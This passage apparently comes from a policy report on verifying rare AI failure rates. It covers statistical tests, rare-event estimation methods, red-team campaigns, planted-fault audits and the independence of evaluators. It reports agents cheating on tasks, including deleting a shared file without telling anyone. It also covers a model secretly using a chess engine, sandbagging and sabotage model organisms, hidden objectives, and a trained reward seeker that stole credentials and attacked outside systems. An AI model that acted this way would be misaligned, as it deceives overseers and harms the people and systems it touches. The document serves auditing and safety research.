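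These penalties multiply, so supporting the example claim would require about 2.5 million clean sessions if the sessions came in families of 25, the grader caught 80% of failures, and the analysis corrected for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. This estimate uses the more pessimistic figure for related trials.

### Stopping early without cheating

The figures in the table above apply only if the developer chose the number of sessions in advance, so they don't cover a developer who sees one failure in 299,572 sessions and then extends the test to 474,000, with one failure allowed in total. A model right at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the first test, and the extension raises its overall chance of passing to 7.6%. A second extension, to 630,000 sessions with two failures allowed, raises it to 9.4%.

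Sequential testing lets a tester check the results during testing, as long as the stopping rule is fixed beforehand. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a version called the sequential probability ratio test, in which the tester chooses two failure rates to compare. For the example claim, these could be the limit, 1 in 100,000, and a lower rate that the developer thinks the model achieves, say 1 in a million. After each session, the tester divides the probability of the results so far at the lower rate by their probability at the limit. This ratio rises slightly with every clean session and falls by a factor of ten with every failure. The model passes if the ratio reaches 20 and fails if it drops to 1/20.

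A model with no failures would pass after about 333,000 sessions. Each failure adds about 256,000 sessions, and two failures in the first 179,000 end the test. For a model that fails once in a million sessions, the test would take roughly 420,000 sessions on average. A fixed-length test that was about as reliable, both at stopping bad models and at passing this good one, would take 630,000. The first test is therefore about a third shorter on average, in line with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's finding of up to 40% fewer trials on average when a capability is truly absent.

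The zero-failure test is still shorter, at 299,572 sessions, but the same good model would fail it about a quarter of the time. Sequential testing mainly helps a regulator who wants to avoid both rejecting good models and approving bad ones.

### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, illustrates the difficulties with counting. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Among 20 models, the cheating rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

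A trial here is one run of an agent through one scenario, and a model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. If every scenario had one variant, each model would have 125 runs, and 0.8% would be one run. But two Anthropic models scored 4.1%, which is not a whole number of runs out of 125, so some scenarios probably have several variants.

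The samples are small, and Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Chance could easily explain the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 1.1%, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance.

The average can also hide a high failure rate in one scenario. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have an average rate of 0.8%. The 20% rate would be more relevant to a customer whose work resembled that scenario.

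More runs of the same scenarios would make the score for those scenarios more precise, but would provide little evidence about others. That evidence depends on the number of scenarios tested, which was 25. Even if Gray Swan had picked them at random from everything agents do, and a model had cheated in none of them, the model could still reliably cheat in up to 11% of scenarios. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios instead of picking them at random, so there is no statistical basis for extending the 0.8% to other tasks. The score is still good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less than most of its rivals on tasks of this kind. Gray Swan keeps its tasks private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. It pays for these public tests itself, by Faisal's account, but also sells private ones to developers.

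Other work suggests that cheating rates change a lot from task to task. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks with shortcuts, such as skipping a check. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Simple changes that made cheating more difficult cut the rate from about 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing success on the tasks.

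Instructions can matter just as much. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra was told that its chess ability was being evaluated. Astra secretly used a chess program in all 20 runs. Hoang thought the model might reasonably count its tools as part of its ability, so he added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled this out, and Astra did not use the program in any of the next five runs. Five clean runs only put the upper bound on the failure rate at 45%, but chance alone would almost never produce such a drop.

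## Estimating failures too rare to count

A developer who can't run 299,572 clean sessions can try to get more information out of each run. Counting failures records only whether each run failed. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities. A tester who can see those probabilities can calculate how likely a failure was even when none occurred. Since 2024, researchers have used this method to estimate failure rates far lower than they could measure by counting.

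Their methods estimate how often a model would fail if users sent it the same prompt over and over, and how likely it would be to fail on the worst of ten million prompts. The example claim involves both, because customers give the agent different tasks, and any one session could go differently if the agent ran it again.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that a single run can miss many requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always wrote the most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

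### The worst prompt among millions

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to forecast how likely a model is to misbehave on the worst prompt in a much larger deployment. For each test prompt, they measure the probability that the model's answer shows the misbehaviour. In most of their experiments, they chose one harmful sentence in advance and calculated the probability that the model would write exactly that sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. They then keep only the ten prompts with the highest probabilities.

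They convert each of these probabilities, p, into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events, suggests that the top end of this plot will often be close to a straight line. Extending the line forecasts the scores of prompts too rare to appear in the test.

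Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the points lie on a straight line, it shrinks by a third of its current value each time the prompts become ten times rarer. One prompt in 10,000 should then have a failure probability of at least about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 at least about 1.7%. The tester should therefore expect 100,000 prompts to include one that makes the model fail about once in 60 tries, even though the worst failure probability seen so far is about 1 in 10,000.

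To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a variant of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful. They made forecasts from a small part of each set and compared them with the results for a larger part. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low.

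A factor of ten is a wide margin for judging whether a rate is below a limit. Jones and colleagues separately forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of many prompts once, which is closer to the example claim than a forecast about the worst prompt. Their forecasts of this chance from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

These experiments used Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and their untuned base versions, all from 2024 and several generations behind current models. The small and large sets of prompts also came from the same source, which favoured the method. Jones and colleagues list adding a margin of error to the forecasts as future work.

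The method did worse on prompts from real users. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low.

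One possible reason is that the line curves upward beyond the test data. Another is that the test set may lack a rare kind of prompt. In Schwarzer and Niekum's game, where the model has to keep a password secret, 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised by a computer search. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test set contains none, its ten highest scores come from ordinary prompts. Those scores may carry little information about the attacks, and fitting a better curve to them can't add what is missing.

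Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model itself until the forecasts are accurate. In the password game, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold and also made leaks much rarer. But the training needs a safeguard against making the model worse. Without one, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. A regulator who receives such a forecast should therefore ask whether the developer trained the model to make the forecast more accurate, since a predictable model can still be dangerous.

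The score can be too narrow. In the password game, it measured only whether the reply began with the password. When Schwarzer and Niekum sampled longer replies from a model they had not yet trained this way, 170 of its 388 leaks came later in the reply.

### Making failures common and working back

For a single prompt, the standard method is importance sampling. The tester runs a version of the model altered to fail more often, and gives each failure a weight that corrects for the alteration. The weight is the probability that the original model would produce that exact output, divided by the probability that the altered model would.

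Suppose an agent can misuse a stray password in two ways, by typing it into a command or by writing a script that reads it. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each way as one exact output. The original model fails in 1 in 100,000 runs altogether, and the tester runs the altered model 1,000 times:

| Failure | Original model | Altered model | Weight | Failures in 1,000 runs | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
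| Command | 6 in a million | 8% | 0.000075 | 80 | 0.006 |
| Script | 4 in a million | 2% | 0.0002 | 20 | 0.004 |

The weighted failures add up to 0.01. Dividing by 1,000 runs gives 1 in 100,000, which is the original model's true failure rate. The tester can calculate the weight of any output from both models' token probabilities, without knowing the original rates in advance. A thousand runs of the original model would almost certainly have shown no failures.

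The method can give badly wrong estimates if the altered model rarely takes one of the routes to failure. If the model writes the script in only 1 in a million runs, a thousand runs will almost certainly include no scripts, and the estimate will be about 40% too low. If a script does turn up, its weight of 4 raises the estimate to 0.4%, which is 400 times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but nearly all of them are too low.

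Angell and colleagues create the altered model by steering. They record the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, take the average difference between the two, and add a multiple of it to the model's activity as it writes. To keep the altered model close to the original, they can blend the two models' token probabilities or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. Their software uses a tenth of the prompts to search for a good combination of these settings.

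Estimates from 1,000 weighted runs mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary runs, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples across the experiments. The paper reports that 500 runs are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It's hard to tell how precise those estimates are, because 10,000 ordinary runs would contain only about one failure at that rate. The comparison also leaves out prompts for which the ordinary runs found no failures.

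An accurate estimate for one prompt may not hold for a slightly different one. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of answering harmfully. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the question 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training, and the worst rewording raised the chance to 28%.

Importance sampling also depends on producing examples of the failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that don't require finding inputs that make a model misbehave, because there are too many possible inputs to search. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods on tiny models that read random strings of tokens. They fitted a statistical distribution to the models' internal activity or output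 scores and calculated how much of it lay in the region that produces a given rare word. These methods estimated rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion better than ordinary sampling did, but generally not as well as importance sampling.

### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Angell and colleagues' method requires the tester to find a direction that makes the model more harmful. Reichherzer and colleagues' method, Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), derives such a direction from the safety training itself. It takes the difference between the model before and after that training and extends it in the reverse direction.

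To amplify the failure, they use the formula

ln p(α) = ln p(before) + α × [ln p(before) − ln p(after)] + a constant

for the probability of each next token, where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, and 0 gives the earlier one. Higher values give models that nobody trained, in which the failure should be more common. If training halved the odds of one token against another, each step of α doubles them again.

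The next step is to find a good value of α. If it is too low, failures are still rare. If it is too high, nearly every output fails and the failure rate levels off, so the trend can't be used to estimate the rate of rare failures. Labelling outputs at many settings to find the right value would be expensive. Instead, the researchers generate a small batch at each setting, 128 outputs in their main example, and measure how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the earlier model. This needs no labels and tracks the shape of the failure curve well enough to show where it starts to bend.

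To estimate the rate, they generate 1,024 new outputs at the chosen setting and label them. In the main example, 124 were failures. For each failure, ALE uses the token probabilities to calculate how fast that output becomes more likely as α rises. The average over all the failures is the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate. ALE then uses this slope to extend a straight line back down to the original models.

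If the amplified model fails 10% of the time and each step back divides the rate by ten, a model four steps away fails on 1 in 100,000 outputs. But an error in that factor compounds over the four steps. If the true factor were 8, the rate would be about 1 in 41,000, and if it were 12, about 1 in 207,000.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 of these estimates with direct counts, for rates as low as a few in 100,000. Of these, 37 were within a factor of three of the counted rate. Each batch of 1,024 labelled outputs also required scanning roughly 2,000 more without labelling them. All the tests used versions of one model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of code.

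The researchers also tried importance sampling on the same problems. For one-line expressions, which can fail in only one way, it was slightly more accurate than ALE when they used about four times as many labels. For longer functions, which can be insecure in several ways, it sometimes failed badly. In one case, the amplified model never wrote the insecure programs that the real model wrote, and importance sampling gave an estimate about 75 times too low, while ALE's was 31% too high. ALE's two worst estimates were about eight times too low and five times too high.

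ALE gives an estimate, not a guaranteed upper bound. For the longer functions, Reichherzer and colleagues calculated 95% intervals for the ratio of ALE's estimate to the direct count. Five of the 12 intervals excluded 1, the value for a perfect match. If the intervals captured all the uncertainty, only about one in twenty should exclude it. The calculation can't account for kinds of failure that are missing from the batch, or for a line that bends.

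An earlier method by Pernice and Aranguri (*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, 2026) also extends a line, but finds the slope by labeling outputs at several settings. They took harmful requests that Qwen 3 4B refused 100 times out of 100, and tried to predict which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 runs. The method predicted this as well as ordinary sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer runs. The test measured how well the method sorts prompts, so it doesn't show how accurate the estimated rates are.

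A comment under their post gives an example of how such a line can mislead. Suppose the original model insults users by calling them a "buffoon" in 1 in 100,000 runs and a "numbskull" in 1 in a million, while the less safe version almost always uses "numbskull". Extending the line back to the original model would estimate only the rate of "numbskull", which is less than a tenth of the true rate of insults.

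### What access each method needs

Most of these methods need much more access to the model than sending prompts and reading answers. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) needs the most. It retrains a copy of the model to fail often, while penalising changes that move it too far from the original, and then applies importance sampling. The training can start from a signal related to the failure, without any examples of the failure itself. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the signal could be the probability of a delete command.

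Yang and colleagues tested their method on more than 300 events, with rates as low as 1 in a billion. For the simplest kind, the appearance of particular tokens, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling at rates between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, even with training included. But the models were GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, both far smaller than current leading models. On GPT-2 Small, 128 samples gave estimates within a factor of about 16 in 95% of repetitions, on average, for events rarer than 1 in 10 million.

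Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged. They generate many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy partial answers that seem to be heading towards a failure and drop some of the others. They adjust the answers' weights so that the total probability stays the same. The estimate is correct on average however they choose which answers to copy, but choosing poorly makes individual estimates erratic. Their best versions base the choice on the model's internal activity.

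In one test with a tiny story-writing model, the true rate of toxic stories was about 1.2 in 100,000. Over 40 repetitions, the method's estimates averaged within a few percent of this rate, but individual estimates varied by more than the rate itself, and the method was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was more accurate than Angell and colleagues' method with the same number of samples, but the failures in that test were not very rare, at 0.25% to 3.8%.

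A regulator might find it more useful that samples from weighted ensembles remain valid if the definition of failure changes. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for a toxic story, estimates from their existing samples were off by about 1% to 14%. Reusing samples from Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58% too low, because the altered model had concentrated on failures as originally defined.

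*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and answers, so the researchers could test two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They generate prompts at random, keep those with the worst results, make variations on them, and repeat. If they keep the worst tenth each time, three rounds reach the worst 1 in 1,000 prompts. The method can work with as few as 200 evaluations.

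Eshra and colleagues' method requires a score that rises gradually towards failure. They scored answers by length for all the models, and also by repetition for the open ones. An unauthorised login has no obvious score of this kind. Their prompts were random combinations of tokens from another model's vocabulary, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

| Method | Access needed | Models tested |
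|---|---|---|
| Tail forecasting (Jones and colleagues) | Token probabilities, or many repeated answers to each prompt | Claude models from 2024 |
| Steered importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | The model's weights | Five small open models |
| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Full token probabilities before and after safety training | Qwen3-8B |
| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Weights, and the ability to retrain them | GPT-2 Small and a small Gemma 2 |
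| Weighted ensembles (Liu and colleagues) | Control over partial answers, and internal activity for the best results | A tiny story model, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B |
| Black-box tail method (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompts and answers only | Ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

For a closed model, the developer would have to run most of these methods itself or give an auditor unusually deep access. The black-box method and tail forecasting can work from prompts and answers alone, but the black-box method is the furthest from measuring a failure rate in ordinary use, and tail forecasting requires far more sampling without token probabilities. In a smaller experiment of this kind, Jones and colleagues had to draw 100 to 500 answers to each prompt.

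### What a regulator could accept

Counting failures in randomly drawn sessions gives an upper bound that holds regardless of how the model works internally, but these estimates do not. They also apply only to failures that someone has already named, because the tester must be able to recognise a failure to amplify or label it.

Nobody has yet shown that these methods work for the example claim. An importance weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound. If each ratio were off by 1% in the same direction, the weight of a 2,000-token session would be off by a factor of about 400 million. Angell and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work, and the other tests mostly used short outputs too.

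Estimating the failure rate precisely for each sampled task would not be enough either. Suppose the model always misuses a password on 1 task in 50,000 and never does on the rest. Its overall failure rate is 2 in 100,000, twice the limit. A sample of 1,000 tasks has a 98% chance of missing all the dangerous ones, and a perfect estimate for every task in the sample would then be zero.

A regulator could still test whether a method works on the model in question by comparing the method's estimates with actual counts under conditions where failures should be common enough to count. The auditor would choose the conditions, such as an earlier version of the model, or tasks that give the model a stronger reason to use a stray password. The developer would have to submit its estimates before the auditor starts counting.

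Suppose the developer estimates a rate of 1 in 1,000 for one of these conditions. The auditor runs 20,000 sessions and expects about 20 failures. If the estimate is right and the sessions are independent, the count will be between 12 and 29 about 95% of the time. A count of 60 would mean the estimate was about three times too low, even though a rate this high should be fairly easy to estimate. Repeating the check at rates of 1 in 300 and 1 in 100 would show whether the errors grow as failures become rarer. With about 20 expected failures at each rate, all three checks would take 28,000 sessions, less than a tenth of what the example claim requires.

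The auditor should also read the real failures and compare them with those from the altered model. If 5 of 20 real failures took a route that the altered model never took, the estimate probably leaves out about a quarter of the true rate. If all 20 took routes that the altered model also took, other routes could still account for up to 14% of failures in that condition, at 95% confidence.

Passing the check would make the method more credible, but the step from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 would still be an extrapolation. A regulator could ask for a safety margin, such as an estimate ten times below the limit. That would have covered ALE's worst underestimate, which was about eight times too low. But for the example claim, this margin would require an estimate of 1 in a million, which is lower than any rate in ALE's tests.

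The regulator also has to decide whether it prefers estimates that are too high or too low. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods on tiny models and found that the ranking depended on this choice. Their own method had less bias, but an older one that tended to overestimate could rank higher when they penalised underestimates heavily. They suggest that overestimates may be preferable in audits for catastrophic risks. They also found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest events because it had found no examples. A regulator should treat such a zero as a failed search rather than evidence of a low rate.

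For now, a regulator could reasonably use these methods to decide where to count failures directly. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that near-perfect benchmark scores can hide the difference between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability, a hundredfold difference in failures. An estimate that one type of task fails a hundred times as often as the others would be a good reason to run most of the direct tests on that type, even if the estimate were off by a factor of ten. To get a rate for ordinary use, the auditor would then weight each type's failure rate by its share of customers' work.

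## Red teams the developer does not control

Counts and estimates both depend on conditions that a tester already knows how to produce, whereas a red team looks for new ones. Its members choose each step based on what the model has just done, so they can reach situations that a random sample of sessions would almost never include. If they find nothing, the model may be sound, or the team may have lacked the skill, time or access to find a fault.

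### What a clean campaign is worth

Kaur gives a way to calculate this. Suppose a regulator is deciding whether a model is unsafe or acceptable. A campaign has probability q1 of finding misbehaviour if the model is unsafe, and q0 if it is acceptable. The chances of a clean campaign are then 1 − q1 and 1 − q0, so a clean campaign multiplies the odds of unsafe to acceptable by

(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)

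If q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.1, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. A regulator who started at even odds should now think there is a 10% chance that the model is unsafe. With a fixed list of prompts that causes failures 0.1% of the time in an unsafe model and 0.05% of the time in an acceptable one, the regulator would need about 4,400 results without a failure to reach the same estimate.

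A more aggressive team might also succeed against nine in ten unsafe models (a q1 of 0.9) but have a q0 of 0.85. A clean campaign by this team multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by only 0.1/0.15, or two thirds, which lowers the regulator's probability from 50% to 40%. Five independent clean campaigns would lower it to about 12%, which is still slightly weaker evidence than one clean campaign by the first team. A regulator can't tell from a published attack success rate which kind of team ran the campaign.

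A team can easily have a high q0 on the example claim, because a model well within the limit in ordinary use might still use a stray password after experts have spent a week pushing it to misbehave. The team could lower q0 by counting only unauthorised logins that nobody pushed the model to make, but that would probably lower q1 too, so the evaluator has to measure both.

The formula treats a whole campaign as one trial. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, they count as one trial because they are neither independent nor alike. Counting them as a hundred trials, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, would shrink the odds by an absurd factor of about 10⁹⁵. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared notes.

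The number of red-team campaigns a regulator needs depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, the regulator should want the odds that the model is unsafe to be no higher than 1 to 100 before approving it. If a campaign has a 0.9 chance of finding nothing in a safe model and a 0.1 chance of finding nothing in an unsafe one, each independent clean campaign divides those odds by 9. A regulator who starts at even odds would reach 1 to 81 after two clean campaigns, and so would need a third.

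But separate teams can share a blind spot. Suppose 8% of unsafe models have a fault that current methods cannot find, and a campaign catches nearly all the others. One campaign still has a q1 of about 0.9, but three clean campaigns would shrink the odds only to roughly a tenth, whereas three independent ones would shrink them to 1 in 729. A second team with different methods is therefore worth more than a repeat by the first.

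### Measuring detection with planted faults

To measure q1, an evaluator needs positive controls, which are models known to misbehave. The team examines several without being told which models are controls, and the share it catches estimates q1. Harmless models mixed in among them provide an estimate of q0. Kaur notes that AI companies routinely build such controls but almost never report how often their procedures catch them. Showing that a team is good takes many controls. To establish at 95% confidence that q1 is at least 0.9, the team would have to catch 29 out of 29.

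Most experiments with planted faults have been far smaller. In early 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) recounts how four human teams then investigated it. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic gave AI agents the same problem. Unlike people, who can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, agents can attempt it many times from the same starting point.

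Other experiments used several models at once. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at AISI about models that hide what they can do. Two of the five models underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but some had been given odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) used three versions of a Claude model trained to sabotage Anthropic's work openly, and two harmless versions. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection, with 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted faults, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and was trained not to confess it.

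| Experiment | Who searched | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | Four human teams | Three teams had the model's internals and training data; one could only chat with it | Three teams found it; the chat-only team did not |
| Hidden objective, repeated | AI agents | Chat, internals and training data | Found in 13% of single runs, and 42% when many agents pooled their findings |
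| Sandbagging | One team of three or four people | Chat and internals, then permission to retrain the models | One of five models classified correctly, then two of five |
| Overt sabotage | One person with an AI agent | About 2,100 test transcripts per model | All five models classified correctly |
| AuditBench | An AI agent, 16 runs per model | Chat, then chat plus one extra tool | Fault found in 35.5% of runs, and 58.0% with the best tool |

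Better access often helped. The AISI team missed a sandbagging model at first and found it only after it was allowed to retrain the models. In AuditBench, though, the three best tools worked by prompting the model in more varied ways. Tools for reading its internal activity helped with some models but not with those hardest to audit.

The type of fault mattered at least as much. Using chat alone, the AuditBench agent identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a planted habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. So a value of q1 measured on one fault may be badly wrong for another. For the example claim, the controls would have to be models that use stray logins in the situations the regulator cares about.

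In the first phase of the AISI game, the team raised false alarms on all three harmless models and flagged one of the two sandbaggers. The only model it cleared was the other sandbagger. AuditBench has no harmless models, so it can't be used to estimate q0. But even if the agent never raised a false alarm, a clean run would only multiply the odds by 0.645 with chat alone and by 0.42 with the best tool.

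The perfect score in the sabotage experiment is encouraging, partly because two of the saboteurs did anything blatant in fewer than 1% of customers' coding tasks, so a random sample of a few dozen tasks would probably have missed them. But at 95% confidence, catching three out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and clearing two out of two is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. The auditor does this job at Anthropic, so an outsider might do worse. The AI agent alone identified only one of the three saboteurs, because its summaries and average scores obscured the incriminating transcripts of the other two.

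Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues let a Claude model learn to cheat in 80 training environments with known loopholes. In simulated security tests, it then stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems, which the model never did before this training. Yet ordinary behavioural tests hardly revealed the problem. Anthropic's checks on its own models before release similarly gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as the real break-ins, because the company had never tested the models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

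Qi and colleagues' model would make a good positive control for the example claim. The regulator or evaluator should also build some of the controls, since a developer could choose faults that its own methods catch. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that outsiders can build such models to check a company's methods. The measured q1 will still be too high if the model under test recognises the test and the controls do not.

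### A held-out red team, step by step

A held-out red team is one whose methods the developer does not know in advance. A regulator could organise one as follows.

1. The developer submits one dated version of the model, with the safeguards that customers get, and keeps it available unchanged until the process is over.

2. The evaluator registers what will count as a failure and what result would sink the developer's claim. Few developers do this for their own tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that none of the reports it examined specified concrete conditions that would falsify the conclusion about the model's capabilities.

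3. The team chooses its methods and leaves a sealed description with the regulator. The developer switches off logging for the test, which the European Commission can already require.

4. The team works through the submitted model and the controls without knowing which is which, as far as that is possible. A very capable new model may be easy to recognise.

5. The budget and stopping rule are the same for every model. A q1 measured over 160 hours of work does not apply to a campaign of 20 hours. If the team may follow up a promising lead after the deadline, the rule has to allow the same extension on the controls.

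6. The evaluator publishes the result whatever it is. If q1 is 0.9, an unsafe model has a 10% chance of a clean campaign. A developer who commissions three independent campaigns and shows only the best has a 27% chance of being able to show a clean one.

7. After a fix, the team retests the new version. It repeats the old attacks, then runs a fresh campaign with methods that the first report did not reveal, because a developer can block the exact inputs in a report and leave the underlying fault in place. The earlier failure stays in the published record.

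Time limits are hard to set well. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper on evaluators who work inside AI companies, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) observe that a fixed deadline can discourage a team from pursuing unexpected findings. An open-ended review needs completion criteria, or the two sides may disagree about when the evidence is sufficient. For a red team, having no clear end point is the worse problem, because a team that can continue until it finds something will have a high q0.

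### What outside evaluators get in practice

Evaluators usually work with much less than this. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three levels of access:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
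| AL2 | Some internals as well, such as token probabilities | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full internals, and the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The EU code asks for "appropriate" access without defining it. The taxonomy matches its access levels to three standards in the code: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Evaluators have often had only AL1 access, for days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The AISI sandbagging team would have needed AL3 access for the retraining that exposed the model it had missed.

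Companies have recently given outside evaluators more internal access. In March 2026, one person from METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR says one of them would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

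Both companies' chief executives have since promised outside evaluators access similar to what employees have. For METR's investigation of the Claude incidents, Anthropic agreed to an initial eight weeks and lets its staff share confidential information. These arrangements are better suited to studying safeguards and past incidents than to estimating how often a model misbehaves for customers.

A company may not fix the faults that outsiders find. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Harvard's Belfer Center, examined 449 outside evaluation reports. Of 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate public response from the company. The study counted a response only if the company described a particular measure, such as a model change or new safeguard, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Companies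 may have fixed other faults quietly, so the share they ignored could be well below 86%, but outsiders can't tell without a retest. Governments also did little in response. The study found that 40 of 211 adverse findings had some effect on policy, with binding action in only one case.

### Who pays, chooses and publishes

An evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to stop looking early or soften its findings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes two common arrangements. Either the developer commissions and pays for the evaluation, which can create a conflict of interest, or it invites an evaluator without paying. The developer controls the terms in both cases, and even an unpaid evaluator may face limits on what it can report.

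A law can require outside audits and still let developers choose the auditor. An Illinois law does this by requiring large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. A regulator could instead collect a fee from all developers and assign the evaluators itself. Developers could still have the right to object to a particular evaluator, as countries can when the International Atomic Energy Agency proposes an inspector.

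Evaluators can also lose their independence by working closely with a company for years, or by hoping to work there. The United States imposes a one-year ban on certain senior bank examiners taking paid work with a bank they supervised. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that evaluators stationed inside AI companies have their findings periodically reviewed by colleagues who work elsewhere.

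Publication rights matter most when the result is bad. The same paper recommends letting developers check a report for factual errors and remove sensitive details, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and discloses whether any removal affects the conclusions. It also mentions exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before publication. Such a clause might persuade a company to take part, but it would make a published clean result much less informative, since readers wouldn't know how many bad results had been withheld.

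### Security and delay

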